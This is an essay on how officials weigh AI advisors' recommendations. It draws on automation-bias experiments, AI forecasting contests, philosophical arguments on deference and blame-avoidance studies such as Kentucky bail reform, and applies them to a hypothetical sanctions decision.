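Other researchers have found that people follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants in the Netherlands to consider a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers reported no automation bias. In a second study, participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source of the advice made no significant difference.

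Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they repeated the design with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. They suspected that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. The stereotype effect is therefore better established for the public than for civil servants.

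The Dutch finding of "no automation bias" is also compatible with people following plenty of wrong advice. It comes from testing whether people favour a machine over a human expert, while Jovchevski and colleagues test whether people follow a machine against the evidence. Someone who believes a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally readily would show no bias in the Dutch test. Learning that officials trust an AI advisor no more than they trust a senior colleague would only mildly reassure a government, since departments that share a model also share its mistakes.

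*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these can correct a faulty system when its error conflicts with their judgment, but they will probably accept any error that agrees with it.

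Selective adherence limits wholesale deference, since officials who reject unwelcome advice still hold views of their own. But it could also hide a growing dependence. Suppose a finance minister already distrusts a foreign government. She accepts the AI's advice to freeze a bank from that country, then sends back its next recommendation, to wait on a different case, for more work. Her staff would see a minister who overrules the AI, even though she approves its mistakes without checking them when they fit her suspicions. South Korean politicians did something comparable in public when they cited whichever of Gemini's answers suited them.

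### How much of this applies to strategy?

The questions in these experiments have correct answers, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or how much the ball costs (5 cents). There is no answer key for whether freezing a bank is worth a quarrel with an ally, and an official who suspects the AI is wrong may be unable to prove it to herself, let alone to a minister. That could make people defer more, because they can't check the advice, or less, because they may feel that the choice is theirs to make. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

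The stakes were also low. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research suggesting that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions become more serious. Military history has examples of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output and of people wrongly accepting it. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct reading that it was civilian. In the 2003 Iraq war, American operators of Patriot missiles accepted the system's wrong classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had already seen signs that the system was unreliable. High stakes evidently don't guarantee that people will be cautious about trusting machines, or that they will judge well when to be cautious.

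Almost none of the participants resembled the people who advise presidents. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's findings as significant for anyone managing people, but their participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers. Senior officials probably reason better than average, and people who did well on a short reasoning test in the first experiment were less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. But experience does not reliably protect people. One study of mammogram readings found that wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level, though the least experienced followed it most, while a study of pilots found that the experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by noting that junior personnel, rather than White House staff,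 identify aircraft. This is a fair defence of their experiment, but it is also a good reason not to apply their results to the White House.

Unlike the participants, policy staff usually have days rather than seconds to decide, and colleagues read their drafts. Crisis simulations come closer to the pressure that leaders face, but most policy is not made in a crisis. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, earning money for correct answers and learning within moments whether each answer was right made people more discerning. Policy staff don't get such quick feedback. A sanctions official may wait years to find out whether a freeze achieved anything, and may never know what would have happened without it.

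The experiments also used advisors that were wrong about half the time. A government would soon drop such an advisor, so a real one would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. For that reason, the laboratory figures may understate how often people follow wrong advice.

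The aircraft task and the puzzles also did not test what happens when an AI leaves something out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only errors in which people act on bad advice, not errors in which people fail to act because no advice prompted them. This matters for strategy because an options paper can mislead by omission even if it contains no false statements.

No published experiment seems to have tested real policy staff on work like their own. A researcher could recruit officials from foreign and finance ministries and give each the same thick file on an invented sanctions case and two days to write a recommendation. One group would work alone, a second would receive an AI's memo with the file, a third would receive the identical memo under a colleague's name, and a fourth would get the AI's memo only after submitting a first view. The memo would be good except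 for one false claim that a document in the file disproves and one sensible option that it omits. Software would record which documents each official opened, which would help separate weak bias from strong.

Such an experiment would be expensive. To tell whether 20 or 35 percent of officials repeat the false claim, a researcher would need roughly 140 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, or about 560 officials in all, for two days each. The experiment would also have to run over many cases to test for habit, because people and offices settle into wholesale deference over time.

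Even then, the planted error would test only whether officials check the evidence. Researchers cannot plant a provably wrong ranking of aims, but they could compare how the officials ranked them. Officials who worked alone might split over whether the missile payments or the alliance matters more, while nearly all those who read the AI's memo agreed with its ranking. In that case, the AI would have changed how they weighed the aims, even if every official caught the false claim.

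## When is deferring to an AI advisor reasonable?

Whether deference is wise depends on whether the advisor makes fewer mistakes than the person would make alone, so the errors in these experiments don't prove that it is unwise. The first argument for governments to defer is that people predict political events badly.

### Forecasting contests between people and machines

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described about two decades of predictions by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their predictions were little or no better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend will continue.

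A few people forecast much better than most. Superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, about dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

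AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several were statistically indistinguishable from them in July on the institute's benchmark, which draws questions from public datasets and prediction markets. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

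Metaculus also matches ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 9 to 20 points a question in four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 their lead was 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. By the summer it was 0.26 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes this lead as far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

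These results have weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus contests use current human forecasts, but the spring bot team consisted of the bots that had finished at the top of that season's table, which no government could have picked in advance. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

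A minister, though, is choosing between an AI and her own office, which probably forecasts less well than ten professional forecasters would. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, questioned claims that AI had matched the best humans, but reported that AI already forecast better than the typical member of the public. A superforecasters' forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

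### Should a better judge's verdict replace your own reasons?

Suppose the minister has an advisor that judges better than she does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting, rather than being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On this view, called preemptionism, a minister who learns that a better judge thinks the bank is guilty should believe it on that basis and stop counting her own evidence for or against.

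The main support for preemptionism is the track-record argument. If the authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasoning into its verdict will on average pull you away from the truth. Doing so may also count the same evidence twice. If the minister doubts the bank's guilt because the payments stopped in spring, and the AI has already taken that into account, she should not lower its estimate again for the same reason.

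Critics of wholesale deference, such as Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, hold that you should treat an authority's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else you know. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange sets out their objections. An authority can overlook a reason that a layperson has. People who have set their own reasons aside will struggle to notice if the authority becomes corrupt. They may also accept a conclusion without understanding why it is true.

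Lange thinks AI makes all of this worse because it shows no hesitation and often gives no reasons. That description fits image classifiers better than the forecasting systems of 2026, which give probabilities and explain them. But an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so a minister who reads it could still understand less than she thinks.

Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back in four situations. In the sanctions case, the minister should hold back if her question lies outside the field in which the advisor has been validated, if the advisor has shown a bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable person or AI disagrees, or if she has a reason that the advisor plausibly did not consider.

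Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but when none of the four situations applies, his minister does what a preemptionist would do. Unlike a preemptionist, she has to keep looking for exceptions, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject. Lange concludes that few current systems meet the standard for default deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

### What to do when you disagree

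A little arithmetic shows how strong the case for deference can be. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the leader with probability *h*, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bank knowingly moved the money. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the AI is right and the leader wrong is *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − *a*)*h*. So the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are:

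*a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*)

Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the leader is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right rather than the leader are 0.27 to 0.07, or about 3.9 to 1. If the AI is right 97 percent of the time, the odds are about 13.9 to 1. They favour the AI whenever it is right more often than the leader, and they rise further if the leader loses skill.

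A leader who knows only that she and the AI disagree should therefore side with the AI every time. In the first example, she would then be right on 90 percent of questions. If she instead trusted her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right on 80 percent.

Her own view is still useful because it tells her how confident to be. In the first example, when she and the AI agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 79 percent of the time. Suppose she thinks freezing an innocent bank is five times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone. Then she should freeze the bank only if the chance of guilt is above 83 percent (five in six). If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely at the start, she should freeze the bank when both she and the AI think it guilty, and hold off when only the AI does. A leader who no longer formed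 a view would see a 90 percent chance of guilt in both cases and freeze the bank both times.

Even someone whose judgment is clearly worse than the AI's can improve a decision, which is a good argument for the total-evidence view. But this holds only if she forms her view before she reads the AI's, since a view she takes from the AI adds no new evidence.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes independent errors, but a leader and an AI that read the same newspapers will make some of the same mistakes. These shared errors strengthen the case for siding with the AI when the two disagree. Suppose that in every hundred questions, the leader also makes 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes, where independence would predict 3. She then makes 22 mistakes that the AI avoids, and it makes 2 that she avoids, so the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement rise to 11 to 1. The harm comes when they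 agree, because they are wrong on 8 of the 76 questions they agree on. Agreement therefore gives her about 89 percent confidence, no more than the AI's answer alone would.

Some AI forecasters lean on the same source, prediction-market prices. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11, none reliably beat the market price it received. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. A market price is a good guide, so copying it isn't foolish. But a secret plan to freeze a bank has no market price, and a system that scores well by following markets may do much worse at judging such a plan.

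The leader may also know something that the AI doesn't. Suppose the ally's finance minister tells her in confidence that his police were using the suspect accounts as a trap, and she thinks she would be five times as likely to hear this if the bank were innocent as if it were guilty. With the 90 percent advisor, the odds of guilt fall from 3.9 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, so she should think the bank is probably innocent. With the 97 percent advisor, the odds are still 2.8 to 1 in favour of guilt. She therefore needs stronger private information to justify overruling a better advisor.

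A leader who has information the AI lacks should share it if she can and ask again, as Lange suggests. Secrecy may prevent that, or her information may be an impression from a meeting that she can't put into words. Leaders can also convince themselves that they have special knowledge when the advice is unwelcome, much as participants in the Dutch experiments accepted predictions that suited their stereotypes.

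On some questions, *a* has no clear meaning. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an organisation in which rational people with the same information can disagree about the best choice because they start from different beliefs about how the world works. He assumes that AI is stronger where data are plentiful and that humans are stronger in novel or ambiguous situations, so his model isn't evidence for that claim. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, has become less sure of it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that human forecasters often fall back on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis. But more analysis won't settle a disagreement about which goals the government should pursue.

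Finally, nobody knows how accurate an AI strategic advisor is, so the 90 percent in these examples is invented. Contest results cover questions such as the price of oil in September, but a minister needs to know what would happen if she froze the bank. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls answers to this kind of question conditional forecasts. It reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

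Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to freeze banks when relations are already deteriorating, so an AI could correctly predict that relations will worsen after a freeze even if the freeze doesn't cause the decline. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI handles cause and effect. They can replay a game from a saved point with one decision changed, which a foreign ministry can't do with real events.

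A government could compare the AI's judgment with its leader's, but this would take years. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the leader 70 percent, they would disagree on about seven of twenty major decisions a year. Showing by the usual statistical standards that the AI was the better judge would take roughly 20 to 25 disagreements, or three to four years, even if events quickly settled every question. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. A department can build a record much faster on small, frequent questions, such as whether a named company will turn out to be a front, and can defer to the AI on those first.

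### Can a leader delegate the choice of ends?

Even a perfect forecaster couldn't tell the minister that freezing an innocent bank is five times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone. A colleague who thought it only twice as bad would freeze the bank at any chance of guilt above 67 percent, so the two could disagree about the freeze even if they both accepted every probability the AI gave them. The best reason to think that leaders cannot delegate the choice of ends on grounds of accuracy is that there is no agreed answer against which to score the advisor.

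A defender of deference could reply that some questions about ends do have answers. An AI might predict what the minister would decide after a week's reflection, or what most voters would prefer, and researchers could check both predictions. If it predicted her considered choices 95 percent of the time, the defender could ask why she should spend the week reflecting. One answer is that the AI relies on her reflection in earlier cases, and would have less and less evidence to predict from if she stopped. She might also change her mind about her aims once she saw what she would have to give up to achieve them. Raz held that authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Whether a state's aims are such a matter is a moral question that an AI's forecasting record cannot settle.

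Leaders' accountability for their decisions is a weaker reason to resist advice. A health minister who relies on a drug regulator can defend that choice by pointing to the regulator's record, and a minister who relies on an AI's estimate of the bank's guilt could do the same if the AI had a track record. If she rejects the estimate merely because she is accountable, she puts other people's interests at risk. In the example above, a leader who always trusted herself over the AI would make 20 more mistakes per hundred decisions. But telling the ally's government that "the AI recommended it" would not explain why the minister valued stopping the payments above its goodwill.

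Separating ends from forecasts is harder in practice, because a recommendation to freeze the bank on Friday contains both. The minister could ask the AI only for probabilities and do the weighing herself, but she would have to do so for every decision, even when the AI's full recommendation is already on her desk. The wider debate about superintelligence has a similar difficulty. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197* (2026), opposes handing the future over to AI, but concedes that strong forces would push towards a handover and that every known alternative looks worse in some way.

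## Does fear of blame push officials toward the machine's recommendation?

Officials have good reason to defer to an accurate AI advisor. Fear of blame can give them a reason to follow its recommendation even when they think another option is better. Blame avoidance means choosing the option that exposes the chooser to the least blame, whether or not it is the best.

Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, passing the buck and finding scapegoats. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, added that politicians attack their opponents partly because people pay more attention to negative messages. A minister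 who freezes an innocent bank and angers an ally can expect years of criticism, while few voters will ever learn of a freeze that worked.

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood found that fear of blame shapes how officials throughout government present their decisions and design their organisations. An agency can give a risky job to a contractor, or replace discretion with a set procedure so that officials can defend themselves by showing they followed it. An AI advisor can protect officials in both ways, because an outside company usually supplies it and consulting it can become a set procedure.

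Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble and avoiding it after trouble occurs. An official who adopts the AI's plan because it will look defensible at a later inquiry is avoiding blame in advance. Her motive is hard to detect, since nothing has gone wrong yet and she has no reason to write it down.

### What an override costs

Suppose the AI recommends freezing the bank on Friday, while a sanctions official would rather go to the ally's regulator first. She has read everything, including the AI's memo, and thinks the AI's plan has a 40 percent chance of failing and her own a 30 percent chance. If the AI's plan fails, she can point to the recommendation and takes 2 units of blame. If her own plan fails after she overrode the AI, people will ask why she ignored it, and she takes 10.

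Her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she follows the AI and 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she overrides it. She therefore follows the plan she thinks is worse. She would override only if her own plan's risk of failure were below 8 percent, because 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. In general, an official who cares only about blame overrides when

*p*(own) < *p*(AI) × *b*(follow) / *b*(override)

where *p* is the chance that a plan fails and *b* is the blame for that failure.

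The units are invented, and only their ratio matters. If she were blamed equally for failure either way, she would choose her own plan, however large the blame. So the distortion comes from unequal blame, and an official who fears blame equally for both kinds of failure still has reason to choose well. Hood makes a related defence of blame, that it can help establish who is responsible.

The official also minds the damage that any failure does to the country. That concern would have to exceed 22 units, more than twice the worst blame she could face, before she overrode the AI. Credit could also lead her to override it if a successful override earned her more than about 3 units and success with the AI's plan earned her nothing. But she is unlikely to get much credit, because nobody will see the AI's rejected plan fail.

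She may also be wrong about the 30 percent. If the AI is usually the better judge, most overrides are mistakes, and unequal blame prevents some of them. In research on American bail judges outside Kentucky, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Fear of blame discourages both groups from overriding, so it prevents good overrides as well as bad ones.

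### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best field evidence that recommendations change the risks officials will take comes from a study of bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 decisions by Kentucky judges between March 2011 and June 2013. Within a day of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The employee could mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which came from a simple checklist of facts such as missed court dates and earlier convictions.

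In June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist didn't change. A judge who already knew the risk level therefore learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

Albright contrasts two accounts of how a recommendation might affect judges. If it only passes on a prediction, judges should have carried on as before. But judges risk more blame for releasing a defendant than for keeping one in jail, because a crime committed after release is public, while nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. If the recommendation protects judges from blame when a release goes wrong, releases without money bail should rise for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones.

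Releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation itself raised releases without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. The rate also rose by about 15 points among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

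The study shows convincingly that the recommendation changed decisions. It is weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason, because Albright could not observe the judges' motives. The legislature had written the recommendation into law, so some judges may have thought they ought to follow it. Judges who disagreed also had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

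The judges did not defer wholesale either. By Albright's figures, they still demanded money or ordered detention in more than half of the cases in which the law recommended otherwise. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, since she measured the terms judges set at the start of a case, not how many people were in jail.

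Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rates at which defendants reoffended or missed court changed little. We would expect this pattern if judges wanted protection from blame when voters were watching. But detention may also be popular, so these judges may have wanted to look tough whatever the algorithm recommended.

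Going against a recommendation can also attract extra blame. Albright recounts how a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal in 2021 over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Bail decisions are more like a sanctions office's routine listings than a decision to go to war. Judges make them quickly and in large numbers, and the same checklist covers every case. The findings therefore apply best to officials who process many similar cases under a standing recommendation.

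### A warning in the file

Experiments on medical malpractice measure the penalty for overriding more directly. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of the jurors sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

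In this case, an AI that agreed with the radiologist protected him by about 6 points, and one that disagreed hurt him by almost 20. Suppose the sanctions official's blame followed the same pattern, so that overriding the AI brought her 1.5 times as much blame as following it (75 divided by 50). She would then override only if her own plan's risk were below about 27 percent. At 30 percent, she would still narrowly choose the AI's plan, even though she thinks it is worse.

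The same research group later tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how jurors judged him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of the brain scan case. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. Nearly 75 percent found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when he read it both before and after.

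In this story, reading the scan twice did not make the radiologist more accurate, yet the jurors were much more forgiving. If the official's penalty shrank in the same way, from 75 to 53, she would override at any risk below about 38 percent, and so would choose her own plan. The comparison is rough because the 50 percent figure comes from the earlier study, which had different jurors. It suggests that forming a view before seeing the AI's advice, which improves decisions for other reasons, can also make disagreeing with it safer.

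Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear was wrong also helped the radiologist. In the version where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives to agree with the AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

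What the AI recommends also matters. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, the doctor faced less liability for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment in favour of standard care brought no similar protection. So an AI protects an official from blame especially well when it recommends what her ministry normally does, since she also has precedent on her side.

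Most of these judgments come from lay people in the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that in some countries, court-appointed experts decide whether a doctor is liable. An official is also more likely to face an auditor or a parliamentary committee than a jury. These reviewers might better understand that a sound decision can end badly, or they might search the file more thoroughly for the warning the official ignored.

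### Do citizens accept the excuse?

Researchers have found that following a machine's recommendation protects officials from blame much less than it protects doctors reading brain scans. This may be because a scan either shows bleeding or doesn't, while citizens expect a public official to use judgment.

In one pair of surveys, more than 2,700 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm or a probation officer had advised him. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation than when he had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the blame scale. When he had rejected its advice to imprison the driver, the increase was about 6 percent, and the difference between following and rejecting was too small to be meaningful.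 Respondents also blamed the algorithm when its advice was bad, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

A repeat of the survey with about 1,400 people found no significant effect in either direction. One possible reason that following advice didn't help is that some respondents thought the judge had given up his own responsibility and held that against him.

Results elsewhere differ on whether using AI reduces the blame governments receive. In a survey experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, respondents blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. In a Dutch experiment, 2,483 participants held government to the same standard whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated, but assigned it more responsibility if it had built the algorithm itself. If that holds for strategic advice, a government that buys its advisor from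 a company would be held a little less responsible for errors than one that builds its own.

Human advisers may still make better scapegoats. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) had people judge decision-makers who had received advice to behave selfishly or generously. Participants rated the adviser's responsibility on a 100-point scale, where 50 meant an equal split with the decision-maker. When the advice was generous, they gave human advisers 37.5 and AI advisers about 35, so most of the responsibility stayed with the person who acted. They also punished people no less for following a human than for following an AI. Research on managers finds that they prefer to share responsibility with a human adviser whom others can blame.

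These results need not contradict the Kentucky findings, because they measure different things. Albright measured how judges behaved, which depends on the blame they expected. An official who wrongly believes that the AI will protect her from blame will follow it just as readily as one who is right, and may discover her mistake only after a failure.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the reputation of the system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts concentrated on the operators'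 mistakes, although poor displays and confusing automation had limited what they could understand at the time.

The law can have a similar effect, because an AI cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors first divided fault among the people involved and the AI, then had to divide it again without the AI. In the paper's example, jurors put 15 percent on the AI, 10 on the victim, 40 on the company that deployed the system and 35 on the user. If they simply scale up the other shares, the victim's rises to 12 percent and the user's to 41, although the jurors have learned nothing new about how the user behaved.

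People who oversee a machine may not expect to be blamed when it fails. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants supervise an automated system with a support tool that limited them to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Those with a single option felt less morally responsible if a crash occurred. They did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible, so part of the responsibility seems to have disappeared.

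An official at the approval stage of the bank decision is in much the same position. If the AI's memo offers only one course and she signs it, she may feel that the decision was hardly hers, but the bank's lawyers will find only her name on the order. If she foresaw that a failure would bring her 10 units of blame whichever plan she chose, her expected blame would be 4 for following the AI and 3 for overriding it, so she would override. The moral crumple zone therefore discourages deference only among officials who expect to be blamed if the AI's plan fails.

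### Leaders and their staffs

Following the advisor's recommendation protects staff from blame more than it protects leaders. An analyst answers mainly to superiors and auditors, who can ask whether she followed the proper procedure. If the department has approved the advisor, "the system recommended it" is at least a relevant defense. Voters are more likely to judge a president by how things turned out.

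Leaders often try to shift blame to others. *The Mandarin*'s "Politicians happy to blame public servants" reports research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that elected officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible when performance data showed poor results, but not when it showed good ones. Staff who expect to be blamed have another reason to want a machine's recommendation on record.

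Passing on blame may be a poor strategy for the leaders themselves. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that citizens viewed executives more favourably when they accepted responsibility in a crisis than when they deflected it. A president who blamed an AI would also be admitting that she had let it decide. Suppose she would receive 8 units of blame for a failure if she had followed the AI and 10 if she had overridden it. With the same risks of failure, 40 percent for following and 30 percent for overriding, her expected blame would be 3.2 for following and 3 for overriding, so she would choose her own plan.

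By the time the president chooses, though, her staff's fears may have shaped her options. Each official who worked on the paper may have had private doubts about Friday's freeze and dropped them because the AI's plan was safer to endorse. The president would then see a unanimous recommendation. If she rejects it and her plan fails, opponents can quote her own officials against her as well as the AI, so the penalty for overriding rises above 10 units. If it exceeds about 10.7, she would follow the AI too.

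Ridicule discourages leaders from using AI advice. Ulf Kristersson's "second opinions" from ChatGPT and Lee Jae-myung's Gemini post both drew criticism, and other leaders will have noticed. Some may consult chatbots less, but others may just stop mentioning it. A leader who hides the advice can't use it to deflect blame, but it can still change her mind. Ridicule will probably also discourage the use of a chatbot on a president's phone more than the use of an official system with a dull name and a place in the briefing process.

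### When the AI makes a good shield

The AI protects officials from blame best when someone with authority has endorsed it, as the legislature did in Kentucky. An analyst who consulted a chatbot on her own initiative has no such protection, and may get into trouble for using it at all. Officials who follow the recommendation are safer still under a standing rule that staff must justify every departure from it but never their agreement, because only overrides then leave a record that an inquiry can criticize.

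Secrecy about the advisor's errors has a similar effect. If nobody knows how often it fails, officials look prudent for following it and reckless for overriding it. Blame is also more unequal when outsiders can see that a plan failed but can't tell how the alternative would have turned out, which is normal in foreign policy.

Two ministries might use the same software under different rules. In the first, the AI's recommendation is the default, overrides require a written defence, and the supplier keeps the error rates confidential. In the second, officials record their own view before they see the recommendation, the advisor's past mistakes are on file, and anyone who approves a plan must defend it as fully as anyone who rejects one. The official who prefers to approach the ally's regulator might face something like the 2 and 10 units of blame from the first example in the first ministry,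 and nearly equal blame in the second. She would overcome her fear of blame and choose her own plan only in the second ministry, but she would also have more paperwork for every plan she approves, including the good ones.

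## What does short decision time do to a leader's ability to weigh advice?

In a crisis, an official may not have time both to write down her own view before reading the AI's recommendation and to defend whichever plan she approves. As the time between learning of a problem and having to act on it shrinks, a department can slide from checking its AI advisor's recommendations to approving them unchecked, even if nobody there trusts the advisor more than before.

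Suppose the suspect bank will probably empty the accounts in five days. Staff take three days to write an options paper, which leaves two days to test it by rechecking the payment records, asking the State Department for objections and phoning the ally's regulator. Then the bank buys software that spots signs of an American inquiry, and it can now move the money within a day. Staff have the AI write the paper in an hour. They can still search the payment records again in minutes, but they drop the call to the regulator, who would have to find the file and phone back from another time zone. If the money could be moved in ten minutes, the minister would have time only to read the summary and sign.

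Software can quickly repeat a search of the evidence the AI has already used. People outside the department take longer to answer, but they might know something the AI doesn't, such as that the ally's police were using the accounts as a trap. A department in a hurry therefore tends to keep the checks that are least likely to turn up new information.

Dropping a check can still be the right choice. Let *e* be the chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that the check would expose the mistake, *L* the damage from acting on the mistake and *D* the damage from the delay. The check is worth making if

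*e* × *q* × *L* > *D*

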